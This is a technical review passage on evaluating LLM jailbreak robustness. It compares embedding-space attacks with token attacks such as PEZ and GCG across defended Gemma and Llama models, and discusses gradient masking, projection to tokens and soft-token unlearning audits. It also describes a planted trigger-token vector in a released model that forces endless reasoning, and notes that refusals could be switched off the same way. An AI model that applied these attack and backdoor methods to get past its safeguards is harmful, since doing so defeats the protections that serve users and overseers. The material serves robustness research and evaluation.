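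A defence can also change the scale of the attack's gradients. Suppose a developer divides all of a model's output scores by ten. The highest-scoring token stays the same, so a model that always picks that token gives the same replies as before. But the attack's gradients shrink by a factor of roughly ten. Adafactor would cancel most of this change if there were no threshold, but with the threshold, many coordinates whose gradients used to lie between 2×10⁻⁶ and 2×10⁻⁵ would stop moving. The attack's success rate could fall sharply, even though every input that worked before would still work.

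Training can shrink gradients as a side effect. Easley and Farquhar's method trains a model's middle layers to represent harmful requests similarly to requests that don't lead to harmful replies. Layers that turn many different inputs into nearly the same representation tend to pass back small gradients. These small gradients partly reflect real robustness, since an attacker has to change the input more to get the same effect. But their attack without the threshold still succeeded almost every time, so the remaining gradients were good enough for an attacker who used all of them.

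A small gradient does not show that a part of the model is unimportant. In a toy transformer with 1,218 parameters, Zhang and colleagues compared two attention heads, the components that determine which other tokens a model draws on. The overall length of the input gradient was 2.7×10⁻⁶ for one head and 0.131 for the other. When they searched for perturbations that would disrupt each head, they changed the main focus of attention in 18.3% of cases for the head with the smaller gradient and in 5% for the other. The model is far too small to support conclusions about Gemma, but the example shows why it is risky to discard coordinates because their gradients are small.

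### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, which spoils the gradient without removing the inputs that succeed as attacks, is common among published defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine image-classifier defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on it. With attacks designed to get around the missing gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

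Scale has caused this kind of mistake before. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) studied a defence that multiplied a classifier's output scores by a constant factor, which made the gradients of its output vanish. Dividing the scores by the same factor restored the gradients, and the paper concludes that the defended network was no more secure than an ordinary one. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), a standard attack on another classifier failed because the computer had rounded almost every gradient coordinate to zero. Rescaling the scores gave a much more accurate result. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero only below about 10⁻⁴⁵, while Easley and Farquhar's code is written to do so below 2×10⁻⁶.

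The comparison with images is not exact. Those gradients vanished because the classifier was almost certain of the correct answer and the attack was trying to push it away from that answer. A jailbreak attack pulls the model towards an opening it considers unlikely. If $z_y$ is the score of the target token and $p_y$ its probability, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1$$

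which is close to −1 when the target is very unlikely. So a confident refusal doesn't flatten the loss by itself. If a defended model has small gradients at the embeddings, the cause must be the scale of the scores or the layers between the embeddings and the output.

One of the warning signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues list is an attack that sometimes fails even though nothing limits how far it can move the input. Such an attack should succeed 100% of the time, and if it doesn't, it needs improving. Easley and Farquhar's attacker has no distance limit when it controls every coordinate, yet the attack failed about half the time against their best defence. They also know that removing the threshold would improve it. In almost all of those failures, then, the search must have missed vectors that would have worked, so the success rate of about one half is not an upper bound on what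 the best vectors can do.

The defended model still has useful gradients, but the evaluator's code discards them, so this isn't masking in the usual sense. How many it discards depends on the defence. Using the same threshold for every defence can therefore make the comparison unfair, because a model whose gradients are typically ten times smaller than another's faces a weaker attacker.

Easley and Farquhar compared their defence with others, including gradient difference, which trains a model to give harmful replies a higher loss and harmless ones a lower loss. They restricted its training settings to avoid "gradient shattering", Athalye and colleagues' term for gradients that are missing or wrong. This precaution protects against broken gradients, but not against a defence that only shrinks them.

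### How to check

The most informative check would be to run the attack at many thresholds, starting from zero, and plot its success rate for each defence, along with the share of coordinates that survive. Suppose defence A's gradients are ten times smaller than defence B's, and A's curve matches B's but is shifted to thresholds ten times lower. A's apparent advantage at any single threshold would then come from its smaller gradients. If A still did better after correcting for the shift, the case for real robustness would be stronger.

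An evaluator could also make the threshold relative, for example by keeping the largest 10% of gradient coordinates at each step and zeroing the rest. Multiplying the loss by a constant would then not change which coordinates are kept, and attackers facing different defences would move the same number of coordinates. Another option is an attack that is unaffected by scale. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that its attack on classifiers gives the same output when all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant. Rescaling the scores can also expose masking that is otherwise hard to detect, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found for one image defence.

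Some checks don't use the defended model's gradients. An evaluator can optimise vectors against the released version of Gemma, where the attack works well, and feed them to the defended version. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if attacks without access to a model's gradients do better than attacks that have it. If these vectors work on requests where the direct attack failed, the direct attack must have missed vectors that work.

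Random search offers a similar test, since random sampling should not succeed where a gradient attack fails. Dubey and colleagues' noise beat a gradient attack, but this doesn't prove that the models' gradients were masked. The noise changed the request's own embeddings, while the gradient attack added vectors after the request, and some requests got extra tries with noise. Still, the noise usually worked within 20 tries, so an evaluator could use it with little compute on every request for which the thresholded attack fails.

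## Five versions of one model under embedding and token attacks

Easley and Farquhar ran their embedding-space attack and PEZ against five versions of Gemma 2 9B: the released model and four copies they had trained further to resist jailbreaks. The embedding-space attack succeeded more often than PEZ on every version, and their own strongest defence resisted both attacks best. But the gap between the two success rates ranged from 38 to 72 points, so an evaluator could not have predicted a version's PEZ rate with any precision from its embedding-space rate alone.

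### The five versions

The released model has only the instruction and safety training that Google DeepMind gave it. It normally refuses a plainly worded harmful request.

Gradient difference, which raises the loss on harmful replies and lowers it on harmless ones, comes from research on making models forget. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark for forgetting, includes it among four methods. Easley and Farquhar train for 50 steps and weight the harmful replies half as much as the harmless ones.

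*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, a training method that changes a model's internal vectors. Training turns the vectors that the model forms during a harmful reply until they are at right angles to the original ones, and penalises changes to the vectors for ordinary conversations. A model that starts a harmful reply should then break off or lapse into nonsense.

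Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA) is Easley and Farquhar's own method. It trains the model to represent a jailbroken request in the same way as a plain request that it would refuse. The training examples pair a plain harmful request $b$, which the original model refuses with reply $r$, with a request $m$ that carries a safety bypass set up by the developer. The main loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(m,b,r)\in C}\mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_{\theta_0}(b,r)\,\|\,f_{\theta}(m,r)\big)$$

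where $C$ is the set of examples, $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original model and $f_\theta$ is the model in training. $\mathrm{KL}_R$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, taken over the positions of the reply. The loss reaches zero when the jailbroken request leads to exactly the same predictions for the refusal as the plain request did. Another loss of the same kind keeps the model's normal behaviour in place.

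A model could satisfy this loss by representing the jailbroken request as before and switching to a refusal only when it writes the reply. LIRA makes that harder by discarding the parameter updates that come directly from the reply positions, so training has to act through the model's representation of the request. On Gemma 2 9B, Easley and Farquhar update only the middle third of the layers, for 25 steps. The method was markedly less effective against embedding-space attacks when they kept the updates from the reply positions, or used only those updates.

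AdLIRA adds an adversary inside the model. After every five LIRA updates to the middle third of the layers, the training procedure freezes those layers and updates the first third once to restore the harmful replies. This finds representations of harmful requests that still get past the middle layers, and the next LIRA updates train those layers against them. After ten of these cycles, LIRA trains the middle layers for another 25 steps and then the whole model for 25.

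Like the embedding-space attack, AdLIRA's adversary uses gradient descent to find internal vectors that lead to a harmful reply, so some of AdLIRA's lead may come from training against something like the test. The natural comparison would be targeted latent adversarial training, an earlier method that also trains a model against attacks on its internal vectors. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* reports that this method outperformed R2D2, a defence trained against GCG, with orders of magnitude less computing power. Easley and Farquhar discuss the method but did not test it, so it isn't clear how much of AdLIRA's advantage a simpler adversary would have produced.

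### Why the token attack had to be stronger

Easley and Farquhar first ran HarmBench's standard attacks on the released version of the smaller Gemma 2 2B as a pilot. GCG and HarmBench's version of PEZ each succeeded about 2% of the time. PAP and PAIR, which use another language model to reword the request, succeeded about 4% of the time, and the remaining attacks hardly ever did. These attacks can't measure much improvement from a defence, because even a perfect defence would lower the success rate by only two to four percentage points.

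They therefore tuned the gradient-based attacks. They ran PEZ with many more steps and added tokens, and let the attacker try several of the resulting prompts on each request. At the end of a run, the attacker kept five prefixes and five suffixes, chosen for both quality and variety. Similar tuning improved GCG much less.

Wen and colleagues found that longer PEZ prompts for image generation kept lowering the loss during the search but did not necessarily produce better images. The prompts that generalised best had 16 tokens. They blamed overfitting to the model that guided the search. This is less of a problem in a jailbreak test, because the attacker searches on the same model that the evaluator scores.

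The stronger PEZ succeeded on 57.1% of requests against the released 9B model. This isn't directly comparable with the pilot's 2%, because the pilot used a smaller model, different requests and a different judge. Still, an evaluator who had stopped after the pilot would probably have greatly overestimated Gemma's resistance to prompts. The embedding-space attack later succeeded 86.9% of the time on that same 2B model.

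PAP and PAIR had the highest success rates in the pilot, but Easley and Farquhar left them out of the main experiment because they found the successes marginal. They consider the remaining problem mostly a policy question about where to draw the line on information with both good and bad uses, and how far a model should trust its users.

The experiment therefore includes no attack that resembles how people write jailbreaks by hand, even though rewording can be the stronger approach. When Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on Mistral 7B, PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests and GCG on 11.2%.

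### The results for Gemma 2 9B

The table gives the success rate of each attack, with the embedding attacker controlling every coordinate. It also gives two measures of how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness. One is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The other is the change in its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with the released model.

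| Version | Embedding-space attack | PEZ | Harmless requests refused | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 95.3% | 57.1% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 44.5% | 0.8% | −0.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% | 2.3% | −0.2 |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% | 0.8% | +0.6 |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% | −0.2 |

The five versions rank in the same order under both attacks, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. Easley and Farquhar combine at least three training runs for each method but don't give the number of test requests. Ten of the fifteen embedding rates they report across three models match a whole number of 128ths (75.0% is 96/128 and 49.2% is 63/128), so my best guess is that they used about 128 requests.

 

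With a test set of that size, the 0.2-point gap between gradient difference and circuit breakers under the embedding-space attack is less than one request, and the released model is only about two requests further away. Under PEZ, circuit breakers and LIRA are about four requests apart. Chance could have reversed the order within any of these pairs. There is firmer evidence that AdLIRA did clearly better than every other version under both attacks.

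The embedding-space attack can also miss differences between versions of the model. It succeeds on about 94% of requests against both gradient difference and circuit breakers, while PEZ succeeds on 44.5% against gradient difference and 22.2% against circuit breakers. With roughly 128 requests, a gap of 22 points is too large to be due to chance. The embedding-space attack can't reveal this gap because it succeeds on nearly every request against both versions. An evaluator who ran only that attack would have concluded that circuit breakers did almost nothing for Gemma, although they cut PEZ's success rate by more than half.

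By contrast, LIRA's embedding rate is 19 points lower than that of circuit breakers, but its PEZ rate is only 3 points lower. Perhaps LIRA's extra robustness is mostly against vectors that no prompt comes close to. Or perhaps some prompts would break circuit breakers but not LIRA, and PEZ is too weak to find them. A stronger token attack on both versions would help settle this.

All five embedding rates are higher than the corresponding PEZ rates, so each held as an upper bound on this attack. The bounds are loose, though. AdLIRA's embedding rate of 49.2% would allow for a prompt attack that works on almost half of requests, but PEZ found working prompts for 1.5%. Five versions of one model are too few to establish how well one rate predicts the other. Beyer and colleagues studied that question with a larger set of models.

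### How the two tests differ

The two columns of success rates come from tests with different rules:

| | Embedding-space attack | PEZ |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The request's own embeddings | 60 tokens before or after the request |
| Length of the search | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Attempts per request | One | Up to ten |
| Judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Human raters, blinded |
| Gradient threshold | 2×10⁻⁶ | None reported |

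Most of these differences favour PEZ. Ten attempts give it a higher success rate than one would, and the threshold limits the embedding-space attack. With one attempt each and no threshold, the gaps between the columns would probably be even wider.

On the other hand, if Gemini was more lenient than the human raters, it inflated the embedding rates. Easley and Farquhar checked Gemini against human judgment only informally, and thought it did quite well. For leniency to explain the whole gap, Gemini would have to have wrongly counted two in five of the successes against the released model and nearly all of those against AdLIRA, which is hard to believe.

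A smaller bias could still affect the comparison between defences. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) graded the same attack results with two automated judges. One gave lower success rates throughout, and the judges disagreed about which of two training methods had produced the more robust model. Simko and colleagues found that judges often classify weak or nonsensical replies as harmful, even when explicitly told to assess real-world harm. Circuit breakers can make a model produce broken text, so their 93.7% is probably the rate most exposed to this error, although Gemini had a separate category for nonsense. Blinded human raters could check this by grading a sample of the replies from the embedding-space attack.

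### The curve over the controlled fraction

Easley and Farquhar also plot the embedding-space attack's success rate as $p$, the fraction of coordinates the attacker controls, rises from 1/32 to 1. The attack succeeded less often against AdLIRA at $p = 1$ than against the released model, gradient difference or circuit breakers at $p = 1/32$, so its success rate against each of those three must have been above 49.2% at $p = 1/32$. Against the released model, controlling 1/32 of the coordinates instead of all of them lowered the success rate by at most 46 percentage points.

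This fits the earlier estimate from Fort's law that even the lowest setting gives an attacker far more control than they should need to jailbreak an undefended model. The results for Gemma 2 2B look similar. The released model and the gradient difference and circuit breaker versions often produced harmful replies at $p = 1/32$, while the LIRA and AdLIRA versions were highly robust.

The curve makes it unlikely that AdLIRA's lead depends on a lucky choice of $p$. It can't rule out that the lead depends on the gradient threshold, because Easley and Farquhar report only one threshold for each Gemma model.

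### Two more models, and what the defences cost

Easley and Farquhar repeated the embedding-space attack on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and on Gemma 2 2B. They report no results from the strengthened PEZ for either model, so the two main attacks can be compared only on Gemma 2 9B.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Harmless requests refused | Change in MMLU | Gemma 2 2B: attack success | Harmless requests refused | Change in MMLU |
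|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 57.8% | 0.7% | +0.4 | 89.8% | 6.2% | −0.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 65.6% | 3.9% | +0.2 | 52.3% | 3.1% | −3.6 |
| LIRA | 40.6% | 0.0% | +1.0 | 18.1% | 2.3% | −2.3 |
| AdLIRA | 28.1% | 0.0% | +2.2 | 9.6% | 3.1% | −5.9 |

AdLIRA ranks first and LIRA second on all three models, which is good evidence that their lead isn't specific to Gemma 2 9B. The other defences are much less consistent. Gradient difference barely changed the success rate on either Gemma model but lowered it by 36 points on Llama, where it did better than circuit breakers. Circuit breakers helped a lot on the small Gemma and hardly at all on the large one.

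The gradient threshold was five times as high for the small Gemma as for the large one, so the two attackers faced different restrictions. The rates of 9.6% for the small model and 49.2% for the large one therefore don't show that AdLIRA protects the small model much better. The rates are safer to compare within a model than between models.

The defences made the two larger models only slightly less useful. But on Gemma 2 2B, which is less capable to begin with, the AdLIRA version refused 3.1% of harmless requests and lost 5.9 points on MMLU, the largest loss of any version.

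Both measures of side effects are also fairly narrow. Easley and Farquhar score MMLU from the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters for its first output token. A model could get worse at writing long answers without lowering its MMLU score or changing its refusal count.

### Who has checked the results

Easley and Farquhar designed the winning defence, chose the attacks, and set the threshold that determines one attack's success rate. To make the comparison fairer, they searched for good learning rates for the competing defences and used blinded raters for PEZ. But they tuned more settings for LIRA than for circuit breakers, including the weights of both losses and the choice of layers. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

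Zou and colleagues used an embedding-space attack to represent a worst-case attacker against models defended with circuit breakers. They reported that it succeeded on 15.7% of requests against Mistral 7B and 9.6% against Llama 3 8B. The Mistral figure was not a valid upper bound, because in their own results PAIR reached 23.3% on the same model. PAIR also did better than the embedding-space attack on the R2D2 version of Mistral, succeeding 59.9% of the time compared with 46.3%.

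A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, attacked the same defended models. They switched to signed gradient descent and started from the embeddings of a sentence asking the model to follow instructions, instead of the row of x's used in the original attack. The success rates rose to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama. They then generated 20 replies per request during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, which raised both rates to 100%. They had not tuned any of these changes. They checked 20 of the successes by hand and found one false positive, but other replies to that request were harmful.

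Easley and Farquhar report 93.7% for circuit breakers on Gemma, which is much closer to these results than to the original ones and suggests that their attack is reasonably strong. But they count one attempt per request, and going from one reply to twenty nearly doubled the success rates that Schwinn and Geisler measured. The same change might raise AdLIRA's 49.2% considerably, even with the threshold in place.

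AdLIRA's PEZ rate of 1.5% needs outside testing too. Schwinn and Geisler mention that other testers were already bypassing circuit breakers with manually written jailbreaks, such as putting spaces between the letters of the harmful text. Trying such prompts on AdLIRA would require access to the trained model but no gradients.

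## Why most successful perturbations do not become prompts

An embedding-space attack usually succeeds with vectors that match no token, and replacing them with the nearest real tokens usually makes the attack fail. This probably accounts for part of the wide gap between the embedding and PEZ success rates on Gemma. An attacker who can adjust enough input values can also make a model output a text that was not in its training data, so some successes depend on information the attacker put into the input rather than information stored in the model. Both effects can raise the embedding success rate far above what any prompt could achieve. The rate still measures a real danger from attackers who can modify the embeddings directly.

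### A small numerical example

Suppose a single embedding has 3,584 coordinates, as in Gemma 2 9B, and the model complies with a probability of 12%, which is −2 in log-odds (0 means 50%). Suppose also that moving any coordinate by one unit changes the log-odds by 0.1, up for some coordinates and down for others. Finally, suppose every other token's embedding differs from this one by 0.1 in each coordinate, with random signs.

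The attacker moves each of the embedding's 3,584 coordinates by 0.01 in whichever direction makes compliance more likely. Each move adds only 0.001 to the log-odds of compliance, but together they add 3.58, which raises the probability of compliance to 83%. The perturbed embedding is only 0.01 × √3,584 ≈ 0.6 from the original token, while every other token is about 6 away. Projecting it onto the nearest token therefore restores the original token and undoes the attack.

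| Input | Distance from the original token | Log-odds | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original token | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Attacked vector | 0.6 | 1.58 | 83% |
| Attacked vector after projection | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Typical other token | 6 | −2.6 to −1.4 | 7% to 20% |
| Best of 256,128 tokens | 6 | about 0.75 | about 68% |

Swapping a token for a typical other one moves the embedding ten times as far as the attack does but changes the output much less. About half of the coordinates move in a direction that helps the attack and half in one that hinders it, so their effects mostly cancel.

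The last row shows that a good token exists. Projection misses it because the attacked vector is far from it. The attacker would have to move every coordinate by 0.65, or 65 times as far, before that token became the nearest. GCG would find it at once, because it ranks tokens by their estimated effect on the loss, not by their distance from an optimised vector. Real models aren't linear, so GCG's estimates are often wrong, but a prompt may still work on them when projection fails.

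### Three projection tests on a reasoning model

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* examined this failure in a real model. The attack places one trained vector before a maths problem, which makes the model keep writing "Wait" or "But" at the end of each step and never finish. In an early test on R1-Llama, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, all 50 replies ran to the 4,000-token limit, compared with 2% of replies without the vector. When the researchers projected the vector onto the nearest token, the attack's loss typically returned to its level before the vector was trained.

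They ran three more tests, all measuring the attack's loss rather than the share of replies that ran to the limit. In the first, they trained two working vectors from different random seeds and evaluated points on the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so a working vector can change slightly and still work. But when they replaced each point with its nearest token, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends.

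The second test added random noise to the vector at every training step to see whether a vector trained to tolerate noise would also survive projection. The model's own token embeddings have a standard deviation of about 0.02 per coordinate. Training converged even with noise ten times that large (0.2), but the loss after projection was high at every noise level. The researchers conclude that projection moves the vector further than it can tolerate. The direction of the move may also matter, because the effects of random noise mostly cancel, like the random differences in the example above, while projection removes whatever the attacker added.

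In the third test, the researchers projected the vector onto the nearest token every 300 steps and then resumed training. The loss fell after each projection but jumped at the next one, and the jumps did not get steadily smaller. Changing the distance measure, reducing the number of dimensions before projecting, and using ten vectors instead of one did not solve the problem. This is a harsh way to search because each projection discards the progress of the previous 300 steps. PEZ keeps a continuous copy of the prompt to avoid this.

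None of these tests searched the vocabulary directly for tokens that work, and their one to ten positions give an attacker much less room than the 60 in PEZ. The results are good evidence that projecting a finished vector fails, but weak evidence about whether some text could trap the model. Nasr and colleagues blame the same conversion step for making gradient-based token attacks "brittle".

### When no token changes at all

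In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much smaller changes. They perturbed embeddings during training to help a model learn several tasks in turn without forgetting earlier ones. To see whether such perturbations would show up in the text, they used Llama 3.2 3B to apply a single gradient step to inputs from six tasks, then matched each altered vector to the token with the highest cosine similarity.

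No token changed on any of the six tasks. The average shift per token ranged from 0.0013 on the two tasks with news summaries and headlines to 0.0075 on detecting anger in tweets. Each vector's similarity to its original token was at least 0.07 higher than to any other token, so none came close to switching tokens.

In a separate evaluation, attacks on the input embeddings cut a baseline model's average task score from 53.2 to 32.3, but Liu and colleagues do not report which tokens the attacked embeddings would project to. Together with the earlier finding about nearest tokens, this drop suggests that an attack can do serious damage without changing those tokens, but the findings don't show both effects on the same inputs.

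Projection can therefore fail in two ways. A small perturbation projects back to the original prompt, while a larger one may project to a new token that doesn't have the same effect. Li and colleagues change the embeddings of the request itself and call their attack "invisible at the prompt surface". If the nearest tokens are still those of the original request, projection returns the plain request, which the model was trained to refuse.

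### The nearest words can be almost anything

An evaluator might hope to learn what a successful attack is doing by reading its nearest tokens. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed why this is unreliable. They trained vectors to make GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, perform a classification task, and added a penalty for moving away from a text of their choice:

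$$\ell'(e) = \ell(e) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert e - E(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

Here $\ell(e)$ is the task loss with vectors $e$, $E(t)$ holds the embeddings of the chosen text $t$, $L$ is its length in tokens, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments used five tasks and 62 texts unrelated to them, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences.

For judging whether film reviews were positive, the vectors' nearest tokens had a word-overlap score of 98% with the chosen text, and accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%. Across the five tasks, the average relative loss of accuracy was at most 2.3%, and the overlap was at least 94% on all but one. A set of vectors can therefore perform one task while its nearest tokens describe a different or even contradictory one.

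The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer texts. With texts of only four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60% when the vectors kept their accuracy. GPT-2 is old and small, but the trend with size gives no reason to expect nearest tokens to be more informative in current models.

Many different vectors can also work. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) notes that when Kuratov and colleagues trained vectors to reproduce a text, different random starting points often led to solutions that were far apart. An embedding search only has to reach one of many solutions, and its loss does not favour those near real tokens.

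### Searches that move towards real tokens

Some methods convert the perturbation into tokens during the search. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses such a method against process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. The attack gives each added position weights over the whole vocabulary, so the position starts as a blend of many tokens. A growing penalty then pushes the weights towards a single token.

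In one case, 50 tokens found this way raised the score by 0.224. They were mostly connecting and formatting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which suggests that the reward model was rewarding text that sounded like mathematics. The method failed on the reward model from the Qwen family, where adding 100 tokens lowered the score from 0.658 to 0.437.

PEZ also takes real tokens into account throughout its search, and Easley and Farquhar's version jailbroke the released Gemma on 57% of requests. Evaluators who want to know how loose an embedding bound is should therefore run a separate token attack, because projecting the successful vectors onto real tokens and counting how many still work would make the bound look looser than it is.

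### Making a model write what it does not know

The second reason the bound is loose is that an attacker can store a lot of text in the vectors, as Fort showed with random targets and Kuratov and colleagues showed with book passages. Models may have seen those books in training, so Kuratov and colleagues also used fan fiction published after October 2024, which the models had not seen. With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens of either kind of text.

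A user can do something similar openly by pasting a text into a prompt and asking the model to repeat it. Nobody would treat the result as proof that the model already knew the text, but an evaluator can easily make that mistake when the text is hidden in a vector.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested how serious the problem is for *unlearning*, training a model to lose particular knowledge without retraining it from scratch. An auditor might attack the unlearned model through its embeddings and, if the attack recovers the knowledge, conclude that it is still there. Chen and colleagues' auditor compares how many added vectors different versions of a model need to produce the same answers. If unlearning worked, the unlearned version should need more of them.

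Chen and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. They fine-tuned copies of the models on these facts and then applied seven unlearning methods. The original models are a good control because they can't have known facts about authors who don't exist.

For each question, they appended vectors and optimised them for up to 3,000 steps to produce the complete answer. If that failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. They repeated everything five times. The average number of vectors needed was:

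| Version of the model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

No difference between versions was statistically significant, though that alone does not prove the versions equal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of these unlearning methods are known to be ineffective, which could explain why the last two rows look alike. Neither caveat affects the first row, where the attack "recovered" the facts from models that never had them about as easily as from models trained on them. With 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

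Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. Their test is less informative because they report no result for the original Llama 2, which had generated some of the test answers. The number of vectors needed also ranged from 4.1 to 6.5 depending only on how they formatted the prompt.

Their last experiment used random strings of printable characters, with no question. A single vector could make the model produce strings of 150 characters, and ten vectors could make it produce strings of more than 400. There are about $10^{296}$ possible strings of 150 such characters, so the model had almost certainly never seen the ones they picked. Some runs got stuck and had to start again from a new random seed, but no string needed more than ten restarts.

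They also checked whether the vectors themselves reveal what the model knew, by training a classifier to distinguish vectors optimised on the never-trained model from those optimised on the fine-tuned one. The classifier could fit its training examples but didn't generalise to the unlearned models.

### How an evaluator can rule out forced answers

Chen and colleagues' critique is decisive against audits whose target contains the answer. Their title is broader than that, though, because an evaluator can leave the answer out of the target, as Schwinn and colleagues did in their Harry Potter test. They had GPT-4 write agreeable openings for the 55 questions and checked by hand that none gave the answer away. For TOFU, they always used the target "Sure, the answer is".

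The unlearned Harry Potter model answered 3.6% of the questions correctly without an attack, compared with 34.5% for the original Llama 2. A single vector shared by all questions raised the unlearned model's score to 25.5%. The best attack optimised on a quarter of the questions reached 28.6% on the rest, and the answers to those questions can't have come from the vector.

Other explanations remain. The success rates are cumulative, so the attack had many tries at each question. When Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 replies per question from the unlearned model without any attack, they found the answer to 27.8% of the questions. Much of the attack's apparent gain could therefore come from repeated tries. Some correct answers might also be lucky guesses, which a model never trained on text about Harry Potter could make too.

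On TOFU, the attacks raised the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers from 0.28 or less to at least 0.49. But overlap can rise just because the reply sounds like a typical author biography. A further experiment could combine Schwinn and colleagues' target with Chen and colleagues' control. Running the same attack on a Llama 2 that had never seen the invented authors would show how much of the gain comes from style and guesswork.

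Che and colleagues guard against answer-forcing by using one perturbation for many prompts, but this doesn't rule out memorisation by itself. They optimised the perturbation on 64 biology questions with four options each, so the answers amount to only 128 bits, while Kuratov and colleagues stored about 4,500 bits in one vector for a similar model. The evaluator also has to score the attack on questions that weren't used in the optimisation.

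In jailbreak tests, a short target such as Easley and Farquhar's limits how much the attacker can supply, but a model that starts with an agreeable sentence may still invent the instructions that follow. Schwinn and colleagues point out that jailbreak evaluations, including their own, generally don't check whether the replies are correct, so a judge may count a confident but useless recipe as a success. This loosens the bound further if prompts that work more naturally would have produced a refusal or a correct answer.

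### Where attackers can reach the embeddings

For a text-only chat service, the continuous attacker is only a test device, because users can submit nothing but tokens. Other systems give attackers more:

| Setting | Access needed to find the attack | Access needed to use it | Vectors the attacker can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open or leaked weights | The model's files | A private copy of the model | Any |
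| Vector planted in a released model | The model's files | A victim who runs the altered copy, then typed text | Any, for the trigger tokens |
| Image input | Gradients from the model or a similar one | Permission to submit an image | Those the image encoder can produce |
| Stored vectors inserted by a retrieval system | Gradients from the model or a similar one | Write access to the stored vectors | Any the system accepts |

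For someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, the embedding success rate directly measures what at least one attack achieves, rather than setting an upper bound on a weaker attack. The rate may still understate what that person can do, because they can also retrain the model. Leaked weights give the same access. A company's fine-tuning service lets customers change the weights but doesn't necessarily let them submit vectors.

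*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* avoids the projection problem by storing the vector in the model. The attacker replaces the embedding of a rare token, "!!!!!", with the optimised vector and publishes the altered model. Anyone who later types those characters triggers the attack. On four models and three sets of maths problems, every reply with the trigger ran to the 4,000-token limit. When the limit was 20,000 tokens, 93% to 100% of replies reached it on the two models tested, while accuracy without the trigger hardly changed.

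The attacker has changed a token's embedding to match the adversarial vector instead of projecting the vector onto an existing token. A prompt attack on the original model would miss this danger because the harmful token doesn't exist there yet. An ideal embedding bound would cover it, at least if the model doesn't reuse its embedding table for output, since the later layers stay the same. The paper demonstrates endless reasoning, not jailbreaks, but planting a vector that switches off refusals would work the same way.

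Image inputs give an attacker partial access to the embedding space. An encoder turns the image into vectors, which enter the language model alongside the text embeddings. Pixels can change in small steps, so the attacker can follow a gradient without finding real tokens. Schwinn and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' finding that models were hard to attack through text but vulnerable through images. However, the attacker can only use vectors that some image produces. An ideal embedding attack can use those vectors too, provided it controls every position the image occupies.

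Most retrieval systems use vectors only to find relevant documents, which they then insert into the prompt as text, so someone who plants a malicious document is still limited to tokens. But Kuratov and colleagues describe several methods that compress a prompt or a long document into a few vectors and feed those to the model in place of tokens. If a service stored such vectors, an attacker who could overwrite them would have the same freedom as an attacker in an embedding-space test. An attacker who could only submit documents would have less freedom, because the compressor would determine the vectors.

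## Do embedding-attack results predict token-attack results across models?

Models that comply more often under an embedding-space attack also tend to comply more often with jailbreak prompts. The attack can therefore be used to compare models and roughly estimate their vulnerability with little compute. But making harmful requests with no attack ranks models at least as well if the evaluator has enough requests. Neither of the two largest comparisons shows that the embedding-space success rate is a reliable upper bound, and one includes a model on which the best prompt attack succeeded more often.

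### Ranking, predicting and bounding

An evaluator might use an attack that needs little compute to rank models by their vulnerability to jailbreak prompts, to estimate how often prompts would succeed against each model, or to set an upper bound on that success rate. An attack can do any one of these well and the others badly.

Suppose a thorough prompt attack succeeds on 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of requests against five models, and an evaluator tries three cheap tests on the same models:

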